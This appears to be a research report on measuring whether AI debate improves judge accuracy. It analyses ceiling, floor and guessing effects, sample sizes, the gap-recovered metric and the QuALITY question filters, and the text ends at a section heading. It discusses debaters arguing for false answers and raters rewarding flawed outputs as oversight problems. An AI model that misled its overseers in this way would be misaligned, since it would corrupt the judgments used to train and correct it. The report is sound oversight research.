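# Ceiling, floor and chance effects in measuring how much debate improves judge accuracy

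## What judge accuracy measures in a debate experiment

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presented it as a way to train systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Researchers have since tested it with both human and model judges. They usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict is correct. If judges are right more often with a debate than without one, the debate has helped them.

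On questions with two options, judges score about 50% by guessing and usually a little below 100% even when they know everything relevant, so debate can only improve accuracy within that range.

### Why a judge might need a debate

Developers train current AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Irving and colleagues note that people can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and can recognise success at others they can't demonstrate, such as a backflip in a robot's body. In the harder cases they describe, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the rater to notice, so the rater ends up rewarding whatever looks right.

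*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science research project. The agent has to make many small decisions, each with several plausible choices, and follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to check the whole output. A second AI system of similar skill could point to the one decision that looks wrong, which would leave the expert much less to check.

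The debate proposal rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as an empirical question to settle separately for each setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how developers would use debate in training. Two systems argue, a human judges, and the verdict determines their rewards. If the verdicts are often wrong, training rewards the wrong behaviour, so judge accuracy is an obvious thing to check first.

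Judge accuracy is still an indirect check. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note that the theoretical promises of debate apply only to debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged. As in earlier experiments, they prompted existing large language models (LLMs) to debate without that training, and they treat the resulting accuracy as a proxy.

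### One trial, step by step

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge's verdict, but the judge must not already know it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) creates this information asymmetry by letting only the debaters read the source text. The texts are long works of fiction, so general knowledge is of little use to the judge.

In an invented trial of this kind, the judge has never seen the story, which is about a pilot on a cargo ship. The question is why the pilot turns back to the moon she has just left. Option A, the correct answer, is that she has discovered false fuel readings. Option B is that she wants to rescue her brother.

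The debater for A quotes a line in which the pilot compares two gauges and finds that they disagree. The debater for B quotes a line in which she takes out a photograph of her brother, and argues that the gauges were an excuse she gave the crew. The debater for A replies that the brother had left the moon a year earlier, and quotes the sentence that says so. Software checks the quotes against the text, so the judge can trust them, but the judge has to weigh the arguments without help. At the end the judge puts 70% on A and 30% on B. The verdict is therefore A, which is the right answer, and the trial is counted as correct.

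The trial would have added the same amount to the accuracy score if the judge had put 51% on A, and nothing if the judge had put 49%. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% the judge's stated confidence falls, although many experiments also collect the confidence itself and some score it separately.

In Michael and colleagues' design, the judge can question the debaters and decides when to stop, with a small penalty for each further round. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, fixed the length at three rounds and capped the transcript at 900 words. Protocols differ more in what puts the judge at a disadvantage. Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text from the judge is artificial, since future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and skill as well as in access to documents. They therefore added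 tasks without information asymmetry, such as mathematics problems, where the judge and debaters see the same material and, in most of the comparisons, the debaters are stronger models than the judge.

### The conditions on the other side of the comparison

If judges are 80% accurate after a debate, we need to know how accurate they were before it to tell whether the debate had any effect. As Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy after a debate may simply reflect what the judge already knew.

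The simplest starting point is the unaided baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when given the question and the two options but no debate or adviser. In the invented trial, the judge would choose between the fuel readings and the brother on a hunch. Khan and colleagues call this judge "naive", and Kenton and colleagues call the condition question answering without the article. Researchers can measure the baseline in a separate condition or ask the same judge before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues ask the same judge twice, with a confidence rating from 0 to 100 each time. This removes differences between judges from the comparison, but it may make people reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given.

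In consultancy, the other common comparison, one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst-case version of RLHF, with a lone expert who may be arguing for something false and a judge who can't verify it. They assigned the adviser's side at random, while Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once for each side.

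A judge who always believes the adviser in consultancy scores 50%, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge with some prior knowledge can therefore do worse in consultancy than unaided, and debate can then beat consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided accuracy. Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue more bluntly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides beats hearing just the wrong side half of the time.

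They also criticize the unaided baseline. Under information asymmetry, the judge of a debate sees excerpts from the story and the unaided judge sees none, so the two conditions differ in information as well as in whether anyone argues. This criticism is fair, and it limits what a gain over the baseline can prove about the effect of argument itself. But the baseline still measures how accurate the judge is without help.

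Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing methods of supervision in general. If an AI system picks its own answer and the judge always believes it, accuracy will be high when the system is usually truthful, even though nobody has supervised it. They prefer to measure how much better an AI system does with the judge when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. However, they show that this measure is equivalent to a score for the judge in debates where two identical debaters speak simultaneously. Their objection is therefore weaker for debate itself, where one side always has to defend the wrong answer, than for comparisons between debate and other methods.

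The upper reference is the accuracy of someone with full access to the needed information. In the invented trial, this would be a judge who has read the whole story. Khan and colleagues call it "a reasonable upper bound" on a non-expert judge's accuracy. A debate judge could exceed it, since two debaters might between them find a passage that a solitary reader forgot. Tasks without information asymmetry have no hidden text to reveal, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as the accuracy of human experts or of the debater model answering alone.

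### The accuracy scale

All of these conditions yield percentages on one scale. The values below belong to an invented study with two options per question.

| Mark | Invented value | Who scores there |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the scale | 0% | A judge who picks the wrong answer every time |
| Chance level | 50% | A judge who flips a coin |
| Unaided baseline | 60% | A judge with only the question and the options |
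| Upper reference | 94% | A judge who has read the whole story |
| Top of the scale | 100% | A judge who never slips, on questions without faults |

The chance level is the average accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. With two options, the scale effectively begins at 50% for a judge who merely lacks information. A judge can still score lower. One who scores 30% is responding to the material but drawing the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because the debater for the false answer argues better.

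The upper reference falls short of 100% because some questions have disputed or mistaken answers, and even well-informed judges sometimes misread or lose attention. Psychophysics, the field that relates physical stimuli to perception, has a standard model of two-choice tests that includes both a lower and an upper limit. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018) describe it in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*. A guess rate of one half sets the bottom of the accuracy curve, and a lapse rate, for errors unrelated to difficulty, lowers the top. *Psychophysical measurements in children* calculates that if people lose track on 5% of trials and guess on those, they can score at most 97.5%, because half of the guesses are right.

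Headroom is the distance in percentage points between the comparison condition and the upper reference. In the invented study, debate has 34 points of headroom over the unaided baseline. If consultancy scored 70%, debate would have 24 points of headroom over consultancy. Headroom therefore depends on which comparison the researchers choose, even when the debates and questions are the same.

A ceiling effect occurs when a measure loses sensitivity because scores cluster near the highest level it can register. A floor effect is the same loss at the lowest level. *Measuring forgetting*, a review of memory research, traces ceiling effects to tests that are too easy for the people taking them and floor effects to tests that are too hard. In both cases, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) explain in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, scores bunch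 up and the measure stops responding to changes in the latent variable, which is what it is meant to track. In a debate experiment, the latent variable is latent discrimination, the judge's ability to tell the true answer from the false one. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the judge's verdicts.

If judges already get nearly every question right alone, their accuracy is close to the ceiling, and a debate can give them a much firmer grasp of each question while barely changing the number of correct verdicts.

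Floor effects are easier to misjudge than ceiling effects. An unaided baseline near 50% leaves debate the most room to improve accuracy, so it isn't a problem in itself. The experiment loses sensitivity when accuracy with debate also stays near 50%. Judges might then have learned something from one protocol and nothing from another, but their verdicts would differ too little to show it. How much the scale compresses differences near 50% depends on how judges turn partial knowledge into a choice. The practical check is to compare accuracy in each condition with chance, never with zero. *Prior high demand is associated with lower subsequent performance*, an attention experiment with three response options, does this by testing whether accuracy in each condition exceeded one in three.

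Researchers can also use a ceiling effect as an excuse for a disappointing result. Šimkovic and Träuble open with a dispute in psychology over a 2008 study, which reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words about cleanliness. A replication found no difference, and the original researcher answered that too many participants in the replication had given the maximum rating for a difference to appear. Others then analysed the same data with several methods and mostly concluded that the ceiling could not account for the null result. The parties agreed that standard tests are problematic near a ceiling, but not on how to show that a ceiling had caused the null result. Someone who blames the scale for a disappointing debate result likewise has to show that the scale caused it.

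### Guessing, headroom and sample size

Guessing, a strong baseline and a small sample can each make debate look less useful than it is. People often treat them as the same problem, but they work differently and need different remedies.

When a judge guesses on some questions, the gain in accuracy understates how many questions debate resolved. Suppose a judge facing 100 two-option questions knows the answer to 20 and guesses on the other 80. On average, 40 of the guesses are correct, for an accuracy of 60%. If debate settles 20 of the questions the judge would have guessed on, the judge knows 40 answers and guesses on 60, for an accuracy of 70%. Accuracy rises by only 10 points because the judge would have guessed half of those 20 correctly anyway. Adding more questions of the same kind won't change this. More answer options per question would reduce the understatement, and an outcome measure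 that uses the judge's stated confidence might too.

A strong baseline leaves little room for improvement. If the judge knows the answers to 80 of 100 two-option questions and guesses on the other 20, unaided accuracy is 90%. With an upper reference of 94%, even an excellent debate can raise accuracy by only about 4 points. Harder questions or a judge who knows less would leave more room for a gain.

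A small sample can miss a real gain. Suppose debate truly raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, and researchers collect 50 verdicts in each condition. The debate condition will still score no higher than the baseline about one time in six, by chance alone. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) defines statistical power as the probability that a test will detect a true effect, and finds that most human evaluations in language technology use too few items or raters to detect small effects. It also warns that when power is low, the differences that reach significance tend to be exaggerated. Collecting more verdicts increases power but doesn't solve the other two problems.

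Guessing, a strong baseline and a small sample also compound one another. The first two shrink the gain a study can expect to see, and a smaller gain takes a larger sample to detect. A study with easy questions and few verdicts therefore has very little chance of detecting a gain.

Even so, a null result is not evidence that debate works. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains that a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, that the study had too little power to detect a real effect, or that the evidence is ambiguous. It lists poor experimental design and low power as reasons why data can be too insensitive to decide. *Replication of null results* points out that null results are more ambiguous when power is lower. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, adds that a conventional significance test can only provide evidence against the hypothesis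 of no effect. To show that an effect is absent or too small to matter, researchers need other tools, such as confidence intervals or equivalence tests, which test whether the data rule out any effect large enough to care about.

Two studies could each report that debate raised judge accuracy by 3 percentage points. If judges in the first study started at 90% and the upper reference was 94%, debate produced 3 of the 4 points available. If judges in the second started at 55% with the same upper reference, debate produced 3 of the 39 points available. When a study reports a small gain from debate, or none, the result may therefore reflect the measuring scale as well as the debate.

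## Statistical theory: how a two-choice score shrinks a real improvement

A simple formula describes how guessing hides part of a judge's improvement. As in the earlier examples, the judge either knows the answer to a question or picks an option at random. If g is the chance level and k is the share of answers the judge knows, then

accuracy = g + (1 − g)k.

With two options, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.5, so each extra percentage point of knowledge adds only half a point of accuracy. With four options, it adds three-quarters of a point.

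The table below follows a debate that doubles k from 0.2 to 0.4. Its last column gives the number of judgments a study needs in each of two groups, say unaided and debate, to have 80% power with a two-sided 5% significance test. The sample sizes here and further on are the author's calculations, rounded up. They use the normal approximation for comparing two proportions, where p1 and p2 are the two accuracies and the constant 7.85 comes from the choice of 80% and 5%:

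judgments per group = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

| Answer format | Accuracy at k = 0.2 | Accuracy at k = 0.4 | Gain in points | Judgments per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 60% | 70% | 10 | 354 |
| Four options | 40% | 55% | 15 | 171 |
| Open answer, no lucky guesses | 20% | 40% | 20 | 79 |

The judge learns the same amount in every row. Two options need about twice as many judgments as four, almost entirely because the gain is smaller. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, and the random variation is similar in each row.

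Vision researchers have the same problem with two-choice tests. *Are you sure?*, a study of visual detection, describes how lucky guesses make each correct response less informative, so that a two-choice test needs roughly twice as many trials as a yes-or-no test. Adding alternatives can help. *Mapping the Contrast Sensitivity of the Visual Field With Bayesian Adaptive qVFM* explains that this lowers the guessing rate and makes accuracy rise more steeply with ability.

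Adding alternatives is harder in a debate, which has two sides. Each extra option needs an extra debater to defend it, or the judge may dismiss it at once. A judge who can rule out two of four options again has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the remaining two.

Faulty questions shrink the gain further. If a fully informed judge scores only u, then accuracy = g + (u − g)k. With two options and u = 94%, doubling k from 0.2 to 0.4 raises accuracy from 58.8% to 67.6%. Detecting that gain requires a sample of 468 per group, compared with 354 if no questions were faulty.

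These figures assume that every judgment is independent. Several judgments by one person, or on one question, usually carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Asking the same judge before and after the debate can reduce the number of judgments needed. Suppose debate changes 20% of all verdicts from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, for a net gain of 10 points. The study then needs about 228 before-and-after pairs, or 456 judgments, compared with 708 across two separate groups.

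### Compression near the ceiling

The guessing model is easy to work with but crude, because it assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974) wrote in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* that this assumption is usually "totally implausible". A judge who has just read a debate will more often lean one way, perhaps on thin evidence.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model decisions under noisy evidence, treats that lean as a quantity. In a simple version, the net weight of the judge's evidence for the true answer varies from question to question along a bell curve with an average of d and a standard deviation of 1. The judge picks the true answer whenever the weight is above zero, so accuracy is the share of the curve above zero. A d of 0 gives 50%, a d of 1 gives 84% and a d of 2 gives 98%. Converting an accuracy back into d is called a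 probit transformation, and d is one measure of latent discrimination.

Now suppose debate adds 0.5 to d wherever the judge starts. The effect on accuracy depends heavily on the starting point.

| Unaided accuracy | Accuracy after d rises by 0.5 | Gain in points | Judgments per group to detect that gain | Judgments per group to detect a 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.1% | 19.1 | 100 | 385 |
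| 60% | 77.4% | 17.4 | 108 | 354 |
| 80% | 91.0% | 11.0 | 157 | 197 |
| 90% | 96.3% | 6.3 | 253 | would need perfect accuracy |

The same improvement in d raises accuracy by a third as many percentage points for a judge who starts at 90% as for one who starts at 50%. If the upper reference were 94%, the judge who starts at 90% couldn't reach 96.3%, and the study would need an even larger sample.

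The last column seems to show the opposite, since a fixed gain of 10 points is easier to detect from 80% than from 50%. This is because verdicts vary less as accuracy rises. At accuracy p, a single verdict has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. *Effect of Chance Success Due to Guessing on Error of Measurement* (Zimmerman and Williams, 1965) derives a related result for test scores. On a test of N questions with a options each, a person who scores X has a standard error of at least √((N − X)/a) from lucky and unlucky guesses alone. For 100 two-option questions, that is 4.5 questions at a score of 60 but 2.2 at a score of 90, because people who know more answers guess on fewer questions.

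The two columns are consistent because a 10-point gain takes a larger increase in d when the baseline is higher. Going from 50% to 60% takes an increase of 0.25, and going from 80% to 90% takes 0.44. Someone who plans a study around a fixed gain in points is therefore assuming a stronger debate at higher baselines. That seems hard to justify in general, particularly near the upper reference, where few points are left to gain. A high baseline usually reduces power, but the falling variance offsets part of the loss. Between baselines of 50% and 90%, the gain from a fixed increase in d shrinks by a factor of three, which alone would multiply the required sample by nine, but the sample grows only two and a half times.

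### Whether 50% is a floor

In the signal detection model, 50% is the middle of the scale, and accuracy falls below it when the average evidence points towards the false answer, making d negative. In the guessing model, a judge who knows nothing scores 50% on average, and judges can score lower only through bad luck. This difference matters a good deal for choosing a baseline.

Statisticians measure sensitivity as information, the squared slope of the accuracy curve divided by the variance of a single verdict. If each verdict carries half the information, a study needs twice as many verdicts to estimate the judge's underlying ability equally well. When judges can be misled, both the slope and the information are greatest at 50% accuracy.

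When 50% is a true floor, a suitable description is the three-parameter model from item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardized tests. de Ayala (2022), in *The Three-Parameter Model*, builds it by compressing an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 into the space above a floor:

accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a sets how sharply the curve rises and c is the floor. The formula is the guessing model with k rising smoothly with ability. De Ayala shows that the slope at the midpoint is 0.25a(1 − c), so a floor of 0.5 halves the slope compared with a floor of zero.

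In this model, information equals a² × k² × (1 − p)/p, where p is accuracy and k is the fraction of the distance from the floor to 100% that accuracy has covered. Near the floor, k and the information are both close to zero. With two options (c = 0.5), information peaks at k = 0.618, or about 81% accuracy. Even at that peak, a verdict provides only about 36% of the maximum information possible without guessing. With four options, the peak is at 68% accuracy and provides 62% of that maximum.

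The next table shows the whole range for two options, as a percentage of the no-guessing maximum. The author also calculated these values, using the same S-shaped curve for both columns.

| Judge accuracy | Information if judges can fall below 50% | Information if 50% is a true floor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 55% | 99% | 3% |
| 60% | 96% | 11% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% |
| 81% | 62% | 36% |
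| 90% | 36% | 28% |
| 95% | 19% | 17% |

The two columns are nearly equal at 95%, so a ceiling effect is a problem on either view. At 55%, they differ by a factor of about thirty.

McKee, Klein and Teller (1985), in *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions*, found much the same with a bell-curve version of the floor model. They studied how precisely researchers can estimate a perceptual threshold from two-choice data, and found that the most informative point was 83% correct. Results near 50% added little information about the curve because its slope is shallow there and random error is large. Across a typical spread of difficulty levels, a two-choice test needed about four times as many trials as a yes-or-no test to reach the same precision. They also warn that testing at difficulty levels where accuracy is high can make estimates much worse if the top of the curve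 is below 100%, as it usually is in debate experiments.

On the McKee curve, the floor effect makes an improvement in ability harder to detect when a judge starts near chance. An improvement of half a standard deviation can raise such a judge's accuracy from 51.1% to 53.3%, and a study would need about 8,000 judgments per group to detect that gain. Higher on the curve, the same improvement raises accuracy from 70.1% to 79.9%, and about 300 judgments per group would be enough.

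There are good reasons to think that judges in debate experiments can fall below 50%. Half of the arguments in a debate are for the wrong answer, and in consultancy a trusting judge whose adviser is arguing for a falsehood will be wrong nearly every time. For school tests, de Ayala notes that estimated floors usually lie below one divided by the number of options, because people who don't know the answer are drawn to attractive wrong options. The same is likely in a debate when researchers choose a tempting wrong answer.

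Evidence from memory research is suggestive but weaker than it might look. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 1,242 people slides of a car hitting a pedestrian, then gave some of them misleading information about the accident. Those people were less accurate on a two-choice recognition test, but that doesn't by itself rule out a floor at chance, since the misleading information might only have erased what they knew and left them guessing.

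The floor account probably still describes some conditions well, such as a judge with no access to a story and two equally convincing debaters. But an average of 50% doesn't establish that the floor account applies, because it could come from a judge who guesses on every question or from one who scores 80% on half of the questions and 20% on the other half.

Data from good judges won't settle it either. de Ayala plots two curves, one with a floor of 0.435 and one with no floor, whose other parameters compensate. The curves differ by less than two percentage points for people of roughly average ability and above, where accuracy is about 61% or higher. They separate only well below that range. At three units below average ability, the curve with the floor is at 48% and the other is at 34%, by this report's calculation from de Ayala's parameters.

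Distinguishing between the accounts would therefore require low scores and many verdicts on each question. If 20 judges see the same question and each has a 50% chance of being right, five or fewer will be right about 2% of the time. Among 100 such questions, we'd expect about two with scores that low. Finding fifteen would be strong evidence that some questions mislead judges. A more direct test would pair a strong debater for the false answer with a weak debater for the true one. If accuracy then fell reliably to 30%, those judges could not have a floor at 50%.

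*Fitting the psychometric function* observes that analysts usually fix the guessing rate at one divided by the number of alternatives, often without verifying it, and that a wrong value can bias the estimate they care about. In a debate study, fixing the floor at 50% would make a judge who was misled into scoring below chance look like one who was guessing.

### Correcting for guessing and dividing by headroom

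If the guessing model is right, solving it for k reverses the shrinkage, giving k = (accuracy − g)/(1 − g). With two choices, g is 50%, so accuracies of 60% and 70% become 20% and 40%, and a 10-point gain becomes a 20-point gain.

Examiners have long corrected test scores for guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the usual rule as the number of right answers minus W/(C − 1), where W is the number of wrong answers and C the number of choices. With two choices, the corrected score is the number right minus the number wrong. Frary points out that when nobody leaves a question blank, the corrected scores are a linear transformation of the number right. The correction therefore adds no information to the raw scores. This applies to debate judges because they normally have to give a verdict.

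Correcting for guessing doubles the random error along with the gain. With 354 judgments in each group, the 10-point gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points. After correction, the gain is 20 points and the standard error is 7.1. The gain is 2.8 standard errors in both cases, so a significance test gives the same result. Zimmerman and Williams make the same point about individual scores. The correction subtracts the average number of points gained by lucky guessing, which is too little for some people and too much for others, so it does not remove the variability from guessing.

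The corrected score also doesn't measure what the judge would have known without guessing. Frary calls "correction for guessing" a misnomer, since people with partial information guess better than chance and keep some of that credit after the correction. On two-choice questions, a judge with a weak hunch about every answer can get the same corrected score as one who is certain of a few answers and has no idea about the rest. Counting right and wrong verdicts can't distinguish these two judges, though their stated confidence might.

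Another common adjustment, performance gap recovered, divides the gain over the unaided baseline by the headroom, which is the gap between that baseline and the upper reference. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) credits the measure to Burns and colleagues, who devised it for a related problem called weak-to-strong generalization. In that work, researchers train a strong AI model on labels from a weaker one and measure how close it comes to a strong model trained on correct labels. A value of 0% means no improvement over the weak model, and 100% means the whole gap has closed.

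The ratio is useful for comparing studies with different amounts of room for improvement. The earlier two studies each gained 3 points, with 4 and 39 points available, so their ratios are 75% and 8%. When the gap is fixed, however, dividing by it adds no more statistical power than the guessing correction does. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a model with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a performance gap recovered of 0.421 ± 0.042. The margin of error is nearly five times as large for the second figure, as expected from dividing by a gap of about 21 points, and the gain has grown by the same factor.

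Performance gap recovered is unstable when the gap between the weak model and the strong reference is small. In one mathematics experiment from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% and the strong reference 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. Each point of accuracy therefore changed performance gap recovered by about 12 points. Accuracy under different training settings ranged from 12.0% to 21.8%, a spread of less than 10 points, but performance gap recovered ranged from 7% (almost no recovery) to 127% (more than full recovery).

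So far the gap has been a fixed number, but researchers usually have to estimate it, and error in the upper reference then adds noise that the raw gain doesn't have. Dividing by the gap is least reliable when the gap is small, which is also when a ceiling effect gives researchers the most reason to do it. Suppose the baseline is 88%, accuracy with debate is 91%, and readers with full access score 94% on 100 judgments. Debate then appears to close 3 points of a 6-point gap, or 50%. But the 95% margin on that 94% runs from about 89% to 99%, so even if the other two numbers were exactly right, the ratio could lie anywhere between 28% and more than 220%. With a baseline of 60% and a debate accuracy of 70%, the same margin would only put the ratio between 26% and 34%.

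The performance gap recovered can depend heavily on the upper reference, as the results of Khan and colleagues show. Debate raised the accuracy of their human judges from 60% to 88% and that of their model judges from 48% to 76%, a gain of 28 points for each. The upper reference for models was 92.5%, so the performance gap recovered was about 63%. For humans, they used a figure of 89% from earlier annotators, which gives 97%. But they regard 89% as a lower bound for their questions, because they kept only those that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. If informed readers would have scored 95%, the human result falls to 80%, and if they would have scored 100%, it falls to 70%. The human judges' lead on this measure therefore depends partly on an upper reference that nobody measured for these questions.

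A simpler option is to report the remaining distance in points. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does this for models that learn human preferences from weak labels. Its best method ended 0.11 points above the strong reference on familiar data and 5.45 points below it on unfamiliar data. This avoids the unstable division, but readers must judge for themselves whether 5.45 points is a lot.

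### Why "debate helps more on hard questions" depends on the scale

The same results can support different correct answers about where debate helps most, depending on how improvement is measured. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 50% to 69.1% on hard questions and from 90% to 96.3% on easy ones. In percentage points, the gain is three times as large on the hard questions. In d, the gain is 0.5 on both. But debate removes 38% of the errors on hard questions and 63% of those on easy ones, so by that measure it helps more on the easy questions.

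Statisticians call a pattern like this an interaction, which occurs when the size of one factor's effect depends on the level of another. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) explained why many interactions are ambiguous when researchers measure the probability of a correct response. His example was a memory experiment in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in the other. That conclusion holds if accuracy rises in a straight line with the quality of stored information. If accuracy instead follows a curve that flattens towards the top, the difference in forgetting might remain, disappear or reverse, depending on the exact curve.

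Switching from percentage points to d can easily reverse which questions debate seems to help more. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 50% to 65% on hard questions and from 85% to 96% on easy ones. The gain in percentage points is larger on hard questions (15 against 11), but the gain in d is nearly twice as large on easy ones (0.71 against 0.39).

Some conclusions survive any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. If accuracy rises on a set of questions, so do d and every other measure that preserves that order. A crossover also survives. If debate raised accuracy on hard questions and lowered it on easy ones, no such change of scale could make the two effects equal. Loftus regards interactions without a crossover as uninterpretable unless the researcher knows something about the shape of the curve. Even a general belief that the curve is S-shaped, as in signal detection theory,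 isn't enough.

This problem also occurs away from the extremes. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, borrow an example from Loftus. Over a distance of 100 km, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves about 14, although neither speed nor time is near a floor or ceiling. They describe floor and ceiling effects as one manifestation of this deeper problem. After surveying textbooks, published articles, psychology students and faculty members, they concluded that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of it, 33 years after Loftus's article.

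This problem can also affect the overall effect of debate. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that in a design with two factors at two levels each, the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable. Suppose debate raises accuracy on hard questions from 50% to 65% and lowers it on easy ones from 96% to 90%. The average effect of debate is a gain of 4.5 points, which is smaller than both the effect of difficulty and the interaction. Measured in d, the average effect is slightly negative. Whether debate helped overall then depends on how we weigh a loss near the ceiling against a gain near chance.

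Loftus's argument assumes that response probability is interesting only for what it reveals about some underlying process, which debate researchers might reject. For a developer who trains an AI system on judges' verdicts, the number of wrong verdicts matters in itself. If the claim is that debate prevents more wrong verdicts per 100 hard questions than per 100 easy ones, percentage points are the right scale and the claim stands. If the claim is that judges learn more from debates about hard questions, accuracy alone can't support it. Researchers who write that debate "helps more" could mean either, and would do well to specify which.

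### Random answers after a below-chance start

When judges start below 50%, accuracy can rise without any movement towards the truth. Suppose a judge begins at accuracy p and then, perhaps confused by a long exchange, answers a fraction r of the questions by tossing a coin. Accuracy becomes

(1 − r)p + 0.5r.

A judge who starts at 30% accuracy and then answers half of the questions at random ends at 40%, and one who answers nine in ten at random ends at 48%. The second judge gains 18 points from a debate that conveyed nothing, and a study with 112 judgments per group would detect that gain four times out of five. A significance test can't rule out this error, because accuracy really does rise and the mistake is in crediting the rise to what the debate conveyed. The problem can arise whenever judges begin with mistaken beliefs or researchers have selected questions that judges tend to get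 wrong.

When a judge starts above 50%, the same confusion lowers accuracy. A judge who starts at 80% and answers a quarter of the questions at random drops to 72.5%. This drop could hide something useful the judge learned from the debate on the other questions.

Random answering can't lift average accuracy past 50%, so a result clearly above that level needs another explanation. The accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judges rose from 48% to 76%, and random answering can account for at most 2 of those 28 points. A rise from 30% to 48% is much harder to interpret, because random answering could account for all of it.

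If the same judges answer before and after the debate, their changes of mind help show whether it steered them towards the truth. If it did, the share of wrong answers they correct should be larger than the share of right answers they change to wrong ones. Comparing counts instead of shares can make guessing look like improvement. Suppose a judge first gets 40 of 100 two-choice questions right and 60 wrong, then answers half of each set again at random. On average, the judge corrects 15 wrong answers and changes 10 right answers to wrong ones. There are more corrections only because there were more wrong answers to begin with, and both shares are 25%.

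## Question selection: how filters set the baseline and the ceiling

A study's questions largely determine where judges start and how high they can score. Questions for debates about a hidden text usually come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice reading test built from stories and articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. Freelance writers read each text and wrote four-option questions, earning bonuses for questions that were hard but answerable.

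Two groups of readers then answered every question. Timed readers saw the question and options first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 to choose. Untimed readers read the whole text. Three of them answered each question in the training set, and five in the development and test sets. They also rated whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text it required, and which wrong option was most likely to tempt someone. The official answer is the one most untimed readers chose. A question belongs to the hard half of the dataset if most timed readers got it wrong.

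### Five filters

Khan and colleagues used only the science fiction stories and kept the questions that passed five filters.

| Filter | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Every untimed reader chose the official answer | Raises the ceiling |
| Fewer than half of the timed readers chose it | Lowers the unaided baseline |
| Every untimed reader rated the question answerable and unambiguous | Raises the ceiling |
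| Untimed readers' average rating for required context was at least 1.5 on a four-point scale | Makes the question harder to settle with one quote |
| The question writer's own answer matched the official one | Raises the ceiling |

The timed filter largely determines the baseline. It tends to remove questions that people can answer from general knowledge or the wording of the options, because they can do so within 45 seconds. But each question has only five timed readers, so the filter is coarse. A question that timed readers get right 60% of the time still has a 32% chance of passing.

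Selecting hard questions also lowers the ceiling, since some questions are hard only because their answers are doubtful. When Pang and colleagues gave three new readers per question unlimited time, the majority answer was correct on 97.0% of questions from the easy half and 89.1% from the hard half.

Requiring every untimed reader to be right recovers some of that loss. Suppose 10% of questions are a toss-up between two options even for someone who has read the story, and readers get 95% of the others right. If three readers must all choose the official answer, toss-ups fall to 1.6% of the remaining questions, and with five readers they fall to 0.4%. The real filter probably works less well, because readers' mistakes aren't independent. A misleading question can lead all three to the same wrong option, which then becomes the official answer. Comparing that answer with the writer's catches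 some of these cases. Writers and readers disagreed on about 4% of the questions Pang and colleagues collected.

The context filter shouldn't change the unaided baseline much, since an unaided judge sees no text. Michael and colleagues, who applied a similar rule, wanted to avoid questions that a debater could settle with a single quote. Such questions would push accuracy with debate towards the ceiling. But the readers barely agreed about how much context a question needed, so the filter removes questions partly at random. Their ratings had a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

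### From four options to two

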